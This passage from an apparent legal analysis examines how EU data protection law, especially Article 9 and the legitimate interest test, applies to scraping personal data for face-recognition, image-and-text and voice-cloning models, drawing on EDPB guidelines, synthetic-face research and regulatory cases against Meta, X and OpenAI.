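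The developer in case A could use this allowance to label a test set by ethnicity and compare error rates, but not to justify using millions of photographs to train the network to recognise faces. Since the amendments, the developer in case B can run similar tests on its model, with the same limit. The allowance is of very little use in case C, because a clone of one voice has no groups to compare.

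### One sensitive item in a mixed dataset

In paragraph 89 of *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that when a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the Article 9 ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. The developer in case B therefore cannot easily treat the ban as limited to a few thousand pictures, discard those and use the rest.

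Read literally, this is a serious problem for web-scale training. A dataset of a billion captioned pictures will contain sensitive items, so the ban would cover the whole dataset, including harmless pictures such as those of mountains, at least where the GDPR applies to them.

The wording about separating data at the time of collection offers developers only a narrow way out. A developer can set its crawler to avoid health forums or dating sites, so those pages never enter the dataset. For the rest of the web, software has to download a picture before it can tell what the picture shows. Korff points out that deleting sensitive items straight after scraping does not help, because collecting them is already processing, and therefore thinks scraping on this scale should almost always come under Article 9.

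The Higher Regional Court of Cologne read the ban more narrowly in May 2025, when it refused a consumer association's request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court also found that the balance of interests favoured Meta. It accepted that the posts would include sensitive data, but it applied the exception for data made public to users who had posted about themselves on public profiles. For other people who appeared in those posts, it held that the ban takes effect only when the person asks Meta to remove the data.

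This argument has some merit, because the 2023 case concerned a company that tracked individual users to build profiles of them, while a model's developer usually has no interest in any particular person. However, the text of Article 9 does not make the ban conditional on a request. The Cologne court ruled in urgent proceedings without referring the question to the CJEU, so nobody knows whether the CJEU would agree.

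### The search engine analogy

The idea that the ban applies only after a request comes from Case C-136/17, *GC and Others*, decided by the CJEU in September 2019. Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages about sensitive matters such as their religion or criminal convictions. Search engine operators copy and index pages without knowing what they contain, so applying Article 9 strictly would have made their services unlawful. The Court refused to exempt operators, but held that the ban applies to an operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when a person asks it to check and remove a result.

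The EDPB's draft guidelines extend this reasoning to generative AI, cautiously. The Board stresses that it is not a general exemption, and the developer has to show that four conditions hold:

- Its processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
- Any sensitive data are incidental and residual, meaning that the developer does not intend to collect them but some get through despite its precautions.
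- It is difficult or impossible to assess whether, and how far, the data include sensitive items, and so to prevent their collection.
- The developer takes measures within its powers to stop sensitive data from spreading.

The last condition requires the developer to do far more than answer requests. Before scraping, it must define precise criteria, filter out sensitive data, and exclude categories of website that are bound to contain such data. After scraping, it must delete any sensitive data as soon as it finds them or somebody plausibly reports them. During training, it must make the model resistant to attacks that extract data, test the model, and filter its output. After deployment, it must constantly monitor the output and block any sensitive data that appear. It must also keep up with better techniques and regularly check that its measures work. The Board mentions machine unlearning,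 which aims to remove the influence of specific data from a trained model, as a longer-term option.

The analogy is weakest at the first condition, and the Board does not explain which similarities count. Like a search engine, the developer in case B gathers huge numbers of pages without reading them. But a search engine can drop a link on request, while the Board itself says a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The developer can only filter the model's output. A search engine also sends people to the original page, whereas the developer uses the content to build a new product.

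The draft also conflicts with Korff's reading of the case law. It tolerates collecting sensitive data and deleting them afterwards, which Korff says is already unlawful. The Board's position seems more workable, because Korff's stricter reading would rule out almost any training on open web data, but it is less clear that the Board's position follows from the Court's judgments. The guidelines are still a consultation draft, and the CJEU could also disagree with the final version.

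Only the developer in case B can really benefit. The developer in case A collects faces on purpose to extract biometric data from them, so the collection is not incidental, and the guidelines cover only generative AI. The developer in case C also collects on purpose, because it looks for one particular voice. Even in case B, taking all these measures only deals with Article 9. The developer must still pass the legitimate interest test for all the personal data in the set.

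## The first two steps of the legitimate interest test: the interest and the need for real data

A controller that relies on legitimate interest must meet three conditions. It must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) restated these conditions in November 2026 in the final version of its *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interest (2026), and told controllers to assess and document all three before they start processing the data.

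Controllers who fail usually do so at the third step, the balancing test, as most controllers in an EDPB digest of past cases did, according to PPC Land. But the second step deserves more attention for faces than for most kinds of data, because developers can now train face-recognition models on pictures of people who do not exist.

### What counts as a legitimate interest

The GDPR does not define a legitimate interest. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB set three criteria: the interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real and present rather than speculative. The consultation version of its guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), has an example of a failure on each count:

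- A company wants to email its customers about electronic cigarettes. Marketing is often a legitimate interest, but EU tobacco law generally prohibits this kind of advertising, so the interest is unlawful.
- A neighbourhood watch group wants to install cameras "for the greater good of society". It mentions no specific safety problem, so the interest is too vague to assess.
- A newspaper wants a database of former subscribers in case it launches a new magazine. It has no concrete plan for one, so the interest is hypothetical.

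The first criterion also covers law outside the GDPR. The EDPB mentions copyright and the practices that the AI Act prohibits, which include untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. A developer in case A (the face-recognition model) whose project falls under that ban has no legitimate interest, so the other two steps do not matter. The same is true of a developer in case C who clones a voice to defraud the speaker's relatives.

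The Board also distinguishes an interest, which is the broader benefit the controller hopes to get, from a purpose, which is the specific aim of the processing. In case A, the interest might be selling software that unlocks office doors, and the purpose would be training a network to tell faces apart. The second step depends on this distinction, because if a developer could describe its interest as "training a network on celebrity photographs", no other data could serve that interest.

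### Commercial aims and vague aims

The leading case on commercial interests concerns the Dutch tennis federation, which in 2018 sold its members' names and addresses to a sports shop. The federation also gave the country's largest gambling company their dates of birth, telephone numbers and email addresses for a telephone campaign. The Dutch regulator fined the federation €525,000 and argued that an interest is legitimate only if some law recognises it.

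In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), Case C-621/22, the CJEU held that an interest does not have to be set out in law, as long as it is not contrary to the law, and that a wide range of interests can qualify. Selling members' details to advertisers could qualify, although the Court left the Dutch court to decide whether it did in this case. A commercial motive therefore does not by itself make an AI developer fail the first step. *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (Wery, 2026), a lawyer's analysis of the final guidelines, finds that they recognise commercial interests more clearly than the draft did, while accepting that some interests weigh more than others.

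The interest must belong to the controller or to a specific third party. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that helping the police to detect crime is not, in principle, a legitimate interest for a commercial company. In its 2024 guidelines, the EDPB likewise warns against confusing a third party's interest with that of the wider community. A face-recognition company would therefore do better to cite its interest in selling a product than public safety. It could perhaps cite the interests of identified customers, but the EDPB thinks it is generally harder to prove that data are necessary for a third party's interest.

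As with the neighbourhood watch group's cameras, a regulator cannot judge from an aim like "improving AI" which data the project needs. The EDPB gives examples of more precise aims that may qualify, such as developing a conversational agent to assist users or a system to detect fraud. It also expects developers to explain what type of model they are building, what it should be able to do, and whether they intend to use it internally, sell it or do research with it.

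This is awkward for the developer in case B, who may not know what customers will do with an image-and-text model. But even if a developer has not decided on a precise use, the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping only recommend that it refer to the objective of building the model and indicate whether this is commercial, public or scientific, and internal or external. This seems more lenient than the newspaper example, probably because the newspaper had no magazine, whereas the developer is already building its model. A statement such as "developing a general-purpose image-and-text model to license to businesses" should pass the first step. It will be less useful at the second, where the developer has to show what it needs the data for.

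### When personal data are necessary

"Necessary" is stricter than "useful" in EU data protection law. Processing is necessary only if the controller "cannot reasonably" achieve its interest "just as effectively" by means that restrict people's rights less. In the tennis case, the CJEU pointed out that the federation could have told its members about the plan and asked whether they wanted their data passed on. This might have served its interest equally well while letting members keep control of their data. The Court again left the final assessment to the Dutch court, but it ruled that the disclosure had to be "strictly necessary".

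For AI models, the second step requires the EDPB's two questions to be answered: whether the processing will allow the developer to achieve its purpose, and whether a less intrusive way exists. If the developer could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary. Otherwise, the amount of personal data must still be proportionate. Safeguards that make people harder to identify can help a developer pass this step, even if they do not make anybody anonymous.

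The EDPB's draft on scraping adds that the GDPR does not prohibit training on large volumes of data, only on personal data the developer does not need. Developers should consider synthetic data before they scrape anything, and replace real data with synthetic data afterwards where feasible. The Board also says that narrowing the collection criteria, instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, "may be crucial" to passing the necessity test.

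The law is less clear on how good the alternative has to be. Under the Court's current wording, it must work "just as effectively", so a developer could argue that any measurable loss of accuracy justifies using real faces. A footnote in the EDPB's opinion on AI models quotes a stricter view. In a 2008 case about a central register of foreign residents, Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court, wrote that an alternative need not be the most effective one and that it is enough for it "to perform adequately". His opinion is not binding, and the case concerned a public authority. But the choice between the two standards could decide case A, because synthetic faces now seem good enough for many uses but not quite as good as real faces for any of them.

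### Training on synthetic faces

A synthetic face dataset contains computer-generated pictures labelled by invented identity. A recognition network can learn from these labels, so researchers can train the same kind of network on real and on synthetic faces and compare the results.

*Beyond Real Faces* (2025) collects results of this kind. One synthetic dataset, IDiff-Face, has 500,000 images of 10,000 invented people. In five standard tests, a network trained on it judged whether two photographs showed the same person. It was right 88.2% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing, and its scores ranged from 80.45% to 98%.

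The paper also compares networks of the same design on three common tests: LFW, which uses ordinary web photographs of well-known people; CFP-FP, which matches frontal views with profiles; and AgeDB, which matches photographs of people at different ages. Networks trained on the largest real datasets scored above 99%, and no network trained on synthetic data matched them. However, synthetic datasets already gave better results than two real ones, CASIA-WebFace and GlintAsian.

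CASIA-WebFace, the celebrity photographs that the 2014 team collected with the help of IMDb, is the better comparison because it has roughly as many images and people as IDiff-Face. GlintAsian is a weaker one, since a model trained on Asian faces may do badly on tests that consist largely of non-Asian faces. Together, the results suggest that a developer gains no accuracy by scraping half a million named photographs, but may still gain some by scraping tens of millions.

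Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and Ouédraogo (2026) go further in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, writing that synthetic datasets can now train models with "accuracy rivaling that of models trained on real photographs". They state this as background, though, and their own experiment is about testing rather than training. Even developers who train only on synthetic faces usually test their models on photographs of real people, so they still process personal data.

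To find out whether this is avoidable, the researchers ran 24 existing face-recognition models on 12 synthetic datasets and 7 established real benchmarks. The synthetic sets varied widely in quality. The two best, MorphFace and Vec2Face, reproduced the relative behaviour of the real benchmarks and disagreed with them no more than the real benchmarks disagreed with one another. A developer who wants to know which of two models is better may therefore not need real faces for that either. But a ranking does not give a model's error rate on real travellers at a gate, and a developer who needs that figure has a better case for using a real test set.

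### Why 99% accuracy can hide a large gap

These accuracy figures come from tests in which about half of the pairs show the same person, and the researchers set the threshold to suit the test. Accuracy is then

accuracy = 1 − (FMR + FNMR) / 2

where FMR is the false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts, and FNMR is the false non-match rate, the share of true pairs that it misses. A score of 99% means that the two rates add up to 2%. If the errors divide evenly, the system accepts one pair of strangers in a hundred.

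That may be tolerable for sorting holiday photographs, but each search against a gallery of a million people would produce about 10,000 false matches. Operators therefore set much stricter thresholds, which can make a model miss far more true matches. In Marshalkin's tests, this happened to the two general-purpose models when the permitted rate of false matches fell from 1% to 0.01%. Neither model had been trained on synthetic faces, so the tests do not show how synthetic training performs at strict settings. They do show that when two models have similar or equal headline accuracy, a regulator still knows little about how they compare at the settings that matter to a bank or a border force.

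A developer cannot claim that it needs real faces because a model trained on them scores 99.5% and one trained on synthetic faces scores 98.5%, unless its product depends on that difference. A campaigner also cannot show that real faces are unnecessary by pointing to a good LFW result from a model trained on synthetic ones. The useful comparison is the share of true matches that each model misses at the false match rate the product will use.

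### Asking people for their photographs

Developers can also recruit people and ask for their pictures, which is the closest equivalent to the solution in the tennis case. A developer in case A cannot ask the celebrities it finds on the web, but it doesn't have to use celebrities. Consent would also satisfy Article 9, which legitimate interest cannot do, although the developer would need a plan for volunteers who withdraw their consent.

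It is hard to build a large enough dataset from volunteers. To match IDiff-Face in size, a developer would have to recruit 10,000 people and collect 50 pictures of each, which is expensive but possible for a large company. The cleaned version of WebFace260M has 200 times as many people, and nobody is likely to get consent from that many. CASIA-WebFace gives a rough idea of what a volunteer dataset of the smaller size could achieve, and synthetic data have already surpassed it. Volunteers' pictures may also be less varied, because a studio session does not capture the same person at both 20 and 50, unless volunteers also provide old photographs.

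So consented photographs alone probably cannot replace the largest scraped datasets "just as effectively", but they look more promising when combined with synthetic data. A developer could train a network mostly on synthetic faces, then use photographs of a few thousand volunteers to adjust it and measure its errors. A regulator could reasonably ask a company that scrapes millions of faces whether it has tried this.

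### The generators learned from real faces

The most serious objection to synthetic data is that the generator usually learns what faces look like from photographs of real people. Many methods also use an existing recognition network, generally trained on named photographs, to check that all the pictures of one invented person look alike. On this view, synthetic data only move the scraping to an earlier stage, where a different company may have done it. Some of the invented faces may also closely resemble people in the generator's training data.

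The objection is factually correct, but it does not settle the legal question. The necessity test compares how intrusive the available options are, so the alternative can still use some personal data. One generator can supply many developers, so they do not each need a copy of the same scraped photographs. It may also need fewer photographs, and it does not always need names. A developer could train one on photographs of volunteers, which would answer most of the objection. The benefit is much smaller if the generator was trained on the same collection of named photographs that its output is meant to replace.

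If regulators look only at what the latest developer does, they also create a bad incentive, because a company can present itself as privacy-friendly while relying on a generator that somebody else trained unlawfully. The EDPB partly addresses this in its opinion on AI models by saying that a company deploying another company's model should appropriately assess whether the developer trained it lawfully, if the model still contains personal data. The same check seems sensible for face generators.

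### What a regulator could infer in the running cases

In case A, the evidence indicates fairly firmly that a developer who scrapes a few hundred thousand named photographs for a prototype or an ordinary commercial product will struggle to show that it needs them, because synthetic faces give better results at that scale. The same would apply to a developer who downloads CASIA-WebFace today.

For datasets of tens of millions of photographs, whether a developer passes the necessity test depends on the standard applied. Under the Court's "just as effectively" standard, it might still pass if it shows that its product needs an accuracy that synthetic and consented data cannot provide. Under Poiares Maduro's standard of adequate performance, it would fail as soon as the alternatives were good enough for the product. The regulator should check where the accuracy target comes from, because a developer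 that aims for the best score on a public leaderboard has chosen a goal that only the largest dataset can meet and that is a poor guide to what its customers need. The accuracy gap is also shrinking, so an assessment from 2024 may already be out of date.

In case C, the voice clone, no synthetic voice can replace the recordings if the aim is to reproduce one particular person. But the reasoning in the tennis case is then more relevant, because the developer knows whose voice it wants and can usually find an agent or an email address and ask. If it only wants a pleasant voice for an audiobook, it can hire a willing actor, so this person's recordings are not necessary.

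The studies on synthetic faces are much less relevant to case B, because they measure how well a network tells people apart, which an image-and-text model doesn't need to do. Its developer needs pictures of people so that the model can, for example, describe a crowded street or draw a convincing smile. Synthetic pictures are also a less plausible substitute here. A generator able to produce the variety of the whole web would itself be a foundation model trained on scraped data, so the objection about generators is strongest in this case.

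The question in case B is therefore whether the model needs recognisable faces and the names attached to them. A developer could test this by training two smaller versions of the model on the same pictures, but for one version blurring or replacing the faces and removing private individuals' names from the captions. It would then compare the two on the tasks it named at the first step. If the altered version did just as well, the developer would have no good reason to keep the faces. If it did worse only on certain tasks, such as recognising politicians in news photographs, that would justify keeping only some faces. The developer could test narrower sources in the same way, for instance by leaving out social networks and measuring how much worse the model performs.

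The EDPB's guidance does not require this particular experiment, and a regulator could accept other evidence. But a developer that has done it will be in a stronger position than one that only asserts that large models need large amounts of data. According to Wery, the final guidelines discourage authorities from unduly replacing a controller's judgement with their own when the controller has acted reasonably, although it remains unclear how far that restraint goes. A developer can hardly rely on that restraint if it never made such a judgement or never recorded it.

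## The third step: how regulators and courts have weighed developers against individuals

A developer fails the balancing test if the data subjects' interests or rights override its own interest, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The GDPR does not set how much weight each side gets. The developer weighs them itself before processing the data, and a regulator or court may later reach a different result on the same facts.

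The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models lists the factors to weigh, and its draft guidelines on web scraping apply them to generative AI. Few decisions involve actual companies, and the best-known concern social networks that train on their own users' posts, which is easier to justify than scraping strangers' photographs.

### What each side can put forward

The developer relies on the interest it named at the first step, which the EDPB advises defining precisely so that the benefits and risks are easier to see. Benefits to the data subjects can also count, for example if a model detects harmful content online or improves access to education.

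Individuals, for their part, have an interest in controlling their data, and they lose that control when someone scrapes a picture they posted for friends or customers and uses it for something else. Their fundamental rights are also at risk. People who think that everything they publish will end up in a training set may publish less, which affects their freedom of expression. The EDPB's draft guidelines add that somebody could use a model, especially one connected to web search, to identify people who meant to stay anonymous, and that deepfakes can harm people's dignity.

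The Board wants regulators to consider the people in a model's training data separately from the people whose data is processed when someone uses it. In case A (the face-recognition model), the first group might be film actors and the second might be shoppers whose faces a client's cameras scan. A developer who argues that its software makes shops safer is claiming a benefit for people who are mostly not in the training data.

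### Nature, scale, children and consequences

More private data weigh more heavily against the developer. Apart from special-category data, the EDPB singles out financial and location data. Ordinary photographs of faces are not on that list, so the many faces in case B (the image-and-text model) do not decide the outcome by themselves. The place and time of a photograph may matter more.

To assess scale, the EDPB considers the total volume of data, the number of people and the volume per person. A dataset can be large on one measure and small on another. A general web crawl holds far more pictures than a collection of named celebrities such as WebFace260M, but probably only a few of most people, while WebFace260M holds many of each person. The Board also notes that information published online is rarely deleted, so a scrape can reach back over many years. It adds that each additional website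 scraped increases the interference.

Children's interests weigh more heavily, and under the draft guidelines developers should skip sites used mainly by minors. This removes only some pictures of children, because parents and schools also post them elsewhere. A developer could run age-estimation software on the remaining pictures and discard those that seem to show a child. Article 9 would probably not apply to this screening, judging by how regulators have treated such software so far.

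The assessment of consequences depends on how severe and how likely the harm is. The Board mentions identity theft, fraud, discrimination and damage to reputation. It also expects developers of general-purpose models to limit harmful uses such as deepfakes. The developer in case B can strengthen its position by making misuse less likely. In case A, the main consequence for people comes from the intended use, which is software that can recognise them.

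### Public availability and reasonable expectations

Under Recital 47 of the GDPR, the assessment should consider whether people can reasonably expect the processing "at the time and in the context of the collection". In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU doubted that Meta's interest in improving its products could override its users' rights, particularly if the users were children. It cited the scale and impact of the tracking and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it.

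The EDPB generally considers people more likely to expect others to process their data if they made it visible to everyone themselves. Other relevant facts are the type of website, any login or privacy setting, whether the person is a public figure or a minor, and whether the person knows that the data are online.

Two of the Board's examples show that people's reasonable expectations depend heavily on the website. Someone who uploads data to an open platform that does not prohibit scraping, and that tells its users scraping may happen, can reasonably expect developers to train on the data. They cannot reasonably expect this if the platform blocks scrapers with a robots.txt file and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be solvable only by humans) and says that it does not allow AI training on its users' data.

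The first example is generous to developers. Elsewhere the Board says that even a complete privacy notice does not by itself make processing expected, so it is odd that a platform's warning would. The approach is also partly circular, since if people come to expect scraping because it is widespread, each new scraper makes the next one easier to justify. The Board limits this by saying that people cannot be taken to expect scraping in all situations, for all purposes and by all controllers.

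The example also covers only the person who uploads the data. A friend in the background of a holiday photograph received no warning from the platform and may not know that the picture exists. This matters a lot for faces because many online photographs show someone other than the uploader.

### Safeguards that go beyond legal duties

If the balance seems to favour the data subjects, the developer can add what the EDPB calls mitigating measures. It gets no credit for measures the GDPR requires anyway, such as publishing a privacy notice or securing the dataset. The EDPB's 2024 opinion gives examples of measures that can count:

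- leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it
- letting people opt out beforehand without giving a reason
- erasing data on request even when the GDPR's conditions for erasure are not met
- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data, so that the developer can investigate
- publishing more about the datasets than the law requires, through media campaigns for example

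An extra safeguard can become a legal duty. In 2024 the Board listed respecting robots.txt as a possible mitigating measure, unless it was already necessary under the second step. The 2026 draft treats avoiding sites that clearly oppose scraping as part of data minimisation, which is a legal duty. If the final version keeps that wording, a developer that ignores robots.txt will have broken a rule before the balancing test begins, and respecting it will count for little in that test.

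### Why the right to object has to work before training

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object, on grounds relating to their particular situation, whenever a controller relies on legitimate interest. The controller must then stop processing their data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for a legal claim.

An objection therefore reopens the balancing test for one person, with a heavier burden on the developer. Suppose a woman hiding from a violent former partner finds a picture of herself outside her new workplace in a dataset. The developer would struggle to show a compelling reason to keep it, since a model trained on a billion other pictures will work just as well without it.

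Deleting a photograph from the dataset after training does not change the model. The EDPB therefore suggests that developers wait between collecting data and training on it, and that they offer an unconditional opt-out from the start. The GDPR does not set a minimum waiting period, and Article 21 does not require an unconditional opt-out. But if a developer starts training the day after it scrapes the data, people have little chance to object beforehand, and a regulator can count that against the developer in the balancing test.

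People also need to know about the training, and the developer has to be able to find their data. In case A, the pictures are labelled with names, so a name is usually enough to find them. In case B, many pictures have no name, so to find every photograph of someone who objects, the developer would have to run face recognition on the whole dataset and process everybody else's biometric data too. The objector's consent would not cover those people, just as the VIPs' consent did not cover the other guests in the EDPB's hotel example.

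The Board's alternative is an opt-out list. People provide details that identify them on particular websites, such as an account name, and the developer excludes their material on those sites, ideally before collecting it. This works for a person's own account but not for pictures of them that others have posted.

### What the draft guidelines ask of scrapers

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026* cover private organisations that scrape outside sources, or use scraped datasets, to train generative AI. They do not deal with companies using their own users' data. As Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, reports, the guidance includes six steps to minimise the data collected, from considering synthetic data to avoiding minors' sites. Apart from the advice on synthetic data, already described, the main demands are:

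- Before collection: define precise criteria and map the data the scrape will collect. Filter out unnecessary categories such as bank transactions and locations. Exclude sites that structurally contain data about minors or other sensitive data, and sites that block scraping.
- During and after collection: remove data with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers. Where feasible, anonymise or pseudonymise the rest.
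- Sources: tell the public where the data came from, as precisely as possible. The Board recommends a searchable list of domain names and web addresses with the collection dates.
- Opt-outs: as additional safeguards, offer an unconditional right to object before training and keep an opt-out list.
- Access: as another safeguard, leave out data that are visible only after logging in. The same goes for data that people do not realise are accessible, such as extra details that a site sends to scrapers but not to ordinary visitors.
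- Memorisation: remove duplicates from the training set and take other measures to stop the model from reproducing its training data or leaking them under attack.

The GDPR normally requires a controller to inform people individually, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In one of the Board's examples, a developer collects 20 years of posts by thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers, and a public notice is enough if combined with other protective measures. In another, the data come from 5,000 people in a closed group whose names and email addresses are known, and the developer must contact each of them. The exception therefore gives large datasets an odd advantage, since scale counts against the developer in the balancing test but helps excuse it from informing people individually.

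The Board gives one example that generally passes the balancing test. A developer of a text model uses only freely accessible content that the data subjects have manifestly made public, and leaves out copyright material whose owners have objected. It also limits memorisation and problematic output, helps people exercise their rights, and publishes its sources. By contrast, the voice-generation company mentioned earlier fails because it adds no safeguards. Most real projects will fall between the two. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that developers who filter, pseudonymise, publish their sources, offer opt-outs and limit memorisation are much more likely to pass.

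The EDPB consulted on the guidelines from 8 July to 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. *Thought for the week* (2026), published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, predicts small but important changes rather than a new structure.

### Can anyone meet these demands?

Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a commentary on a law firm's blog, makes the most substantial criticism. It argues that the Board admits a crawler's operator may not know what it has collected, then imposes duties that require this knowledge. The developer has to write precise criteria and exclude certain data before it has seen any of it. The criticism is partly right, because a developer can exclude a health forum by its address but cannot know in advance which personal blogs mention an illness. The Board's duties are easier to accept as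 duties of care. Privacy World reads them similarly, saying that a developer complies by keeping a defensible record of diligence rather than by proving that it has reduced the interference.

Privacy World also argues that output filters should not count in the developer's favour, because the data stay in the model and the filters only hide them. On this view, counting them makes the balancing test measure the developer's effort instead of the effect on people. That seems too strong, since a filter that stops strangers from obtaining somebody's address does reduce the harm to that person. But the objection is stronger once a developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

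Copyright is a further problem. The Board's example that passes the balancing test does so partly because it excludes protected works whose owners have objected, but data protection authorities generally cannot decide whether a scraper has infringed copyright or a database right. Privacy World points out that they may lack the necessary evidence, such as licences and correspondence between the parties.

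Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* (2026) criticises the rule on robots.txt. Zyte has an obvious interest because it sells scraping services, but its main point is fair. Website owners write these files, not the people whose data are on the site, so the rule treats a 30-year-old technical convention as a sign of what individuals want. A platform could also block outside scrapers while training on the same posts itself, which would favour the companies that already hold the most data. The rule is still useful evidence of what users can expect, though it is a poor record of what each of them has chosen. The American privacy group EPIC, by contrast, has urged the Board to go further.

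### The French and British positions

CNIL had taken a similar position in June 2025 in its recommendations on legitimate interest and web scraping. It accepted that developers can often rely on legitimate interest to train on public web data if they have strong safeguards. CNIL said developers should set precise collection criteria, filter out data they don't need, delete any irrelevant data they still collect, and avoid sites that oppose scraping through robots.txt or CAPTCHAs. It also suggested excluding particularly sensitive sites and giving people an early, unconditional right to object. The EDPB's draft includes much of the same advice, so a developer that followed CNIL's recommendations would not have to change much.

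In the United Kingdom, the ICO became stricter after consulting on generative AI. According to ITPro's *Generative AI training in the crosshairs*, its initial view was that most generative AI training was possible only with large-scale scraping, which made the necessity step fairly easy to pass. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* notes that it then heard developers have other ways to collect data. It updated its position, which Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response* describes as "more robust", but it still regards legitimate interest as the only available legal basis for training on scraped data. The ICO also treats scraping as high-risk "invisible processing", and warns that developers who leave people unable to exercise their rights will probably struggle to pass the balancing test.

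On 8 October 2026, the British regulator named ten developers that had changed their handling of personal data or promised to do so, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the changes cover clearer information, stronger ways to exercise rights, and tougher checks on safeguards. The regulator still said that current training practices make it hard to comply with the law, and has raised this with the government. An eleventh company, xAI, is still under formal investigation over its chatbot Grok.

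The Information Commission had by then replaced the ICO, taking over its functions on 30 September, according to the government's announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Jameson's *Mind the gap* (2026), a lawyer's comparison, finds that British and EU expectations broadly align but differ in practical detail, documentation and the treatment of special-category data.

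### Meta in Ireland and Cologne

Meta announced in 2024 that it would train its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. That June, the privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 European countries. Meta paused the plan at the request of its lead authority, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC then requested the 2024 opinion from the EDPB.

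In April 2025 Meta announced a revised plan to start training on 27 May. It would use adults' public posts and comments and people's conversations with its AI assistant, but not private messages. It notified users in its apps and by email about six weeks ahead and gave them an objection form. On 21 May the DPC said that Meta had improved its notices, made the form easier to use, and added measures such as de-identification and filters on the training data and output. The DPC did not block the training, but told Meta to report in October on how well these measures worked.

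On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the request of a consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, to stop the training, in the ruling discussed earlier for its view of sensitive data. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. In the balancing test, it accepted that the training would affect very many people, including children and others who appear in adults' posts. Several facts nevertheless favoured Meta:

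- The posts were already public, and search engines could find them.
- Meta had told users, who could object or make their posts private.
- Meta said that it would remove direct identifiers such as names, email addresses and postal addresses.
- The DPC, as lead authority, had decided not to intervene.

The court doubted that users could have foreseen AI training on posts made before Meta's 2024 announcement, but it still found that the balance favoured Meta. Users' expectations can therefore count against a developer without deciding the case. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and the CJEU has not yet considered the question.

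noyb thinks the whole approach is wrong. In a cease-and-desist letter in May 2025, it argued that Meta should ask for consent, especially since the CJEU had already rejected legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's personalised advertising. It said that Meta could train on the posts of the minority who agreed, and that other AI companies manage without social network data. It also argued that Meta could not honour people's other rights once it had trained a model and released it for download, and that an opt-out puts the burden on the user.

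Meta replied that noyb was wrong on the facts and the law. The company said it had followed the EDPB's opinion and that its users had a clear way to object. It also argued that models need European data to understand European languages and culture.

The dispute is largely about how much data Meta needs. If posts from a tenth of users would produce an equally good model, Meta would fail the necessity test, and its interests would not need to be weighed against those of users. The Cologne court accepted that Meta needed large amounts of data, but in urgent proceedings it could examine the evidence only briefly, and nobody outside Meta has shown how performance changes with the number of users. noyb's comparison with the advertising case is weaker, because there Meta built profiles of individual users, while here it mixes posts into a dataset to train a general model. The argument that consent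 would be practical is stronger against Meta than against a web scraper, because Meta can ask every user directly.

### X and OpenAI

From 7 May 2024, X (formerly Twitter) used European users' public posts to train Grok, and it introduced an opt-out only later. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court, using an emergency power for the first time. It said X had processed many users' data before the protections were in place. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended in September when X made that undertaking permanent.

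No court ruled on the balance of interests in the X case, so it carries less legal weight than the Cologne one. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. X and Meta both trained on public posts and offered an opt-out, but Meta's users had six weeks to object before training started. That chance to object beforehand probably mattered more to the regulator than any difference in the data.

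In March 2023 the Italian regulator, the Garante, temporarily restricted OpenAI's ChatGPT in Italy. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not informed people properly, and had no adequate age check to protect children. OpenAI had by then set up its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Garante passed the file to the DPC to examine any continuing violations.

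The Garante's finding on the legal basis concerned timing more than the result of the test. A developer that works out its justification after launch has not done the assessment the GDPR requires, even if the assessment would have succeeded. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and the Court of Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Developers should therefore not treat the Garante's decision as settled law, but their duty to do the assessment beforehand does not depend on that decision.

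### Cases A and B side by side

The comparison below assumes that the developer in case A has an Article 9 exception and that its scraping falls outside the AI Act's ban. If either assumption is false, the developer's case fails before this step.

| Factor | Case A: face recognition | Case B: image-and-text model |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the data | Named portraits, which the network converts into embeddings that single people out | Mostly ordinary pictures, some with faces and names |
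| Scale | Fewer people, many pictures of each | Far more people, usually few pictures of each |
| Children | Child actors and childhood photographs of celebrities | Family and school pictures |
| Public availability | Often published by studios, newspapers and fans | Some posted by the people shown, many by others |
| Reasonable expectations | Celebrities expect publicity, but not face-recognition training | Growing awareness of scraping, but little on sites that block it |
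| Consequences | Recognition of people is the intended use | Leaks and deepfakes, which the developer can make less likely |
| Safeguards | Opt-out by name is practical | Filters and deduplication help, but unnamed people are hard to find |

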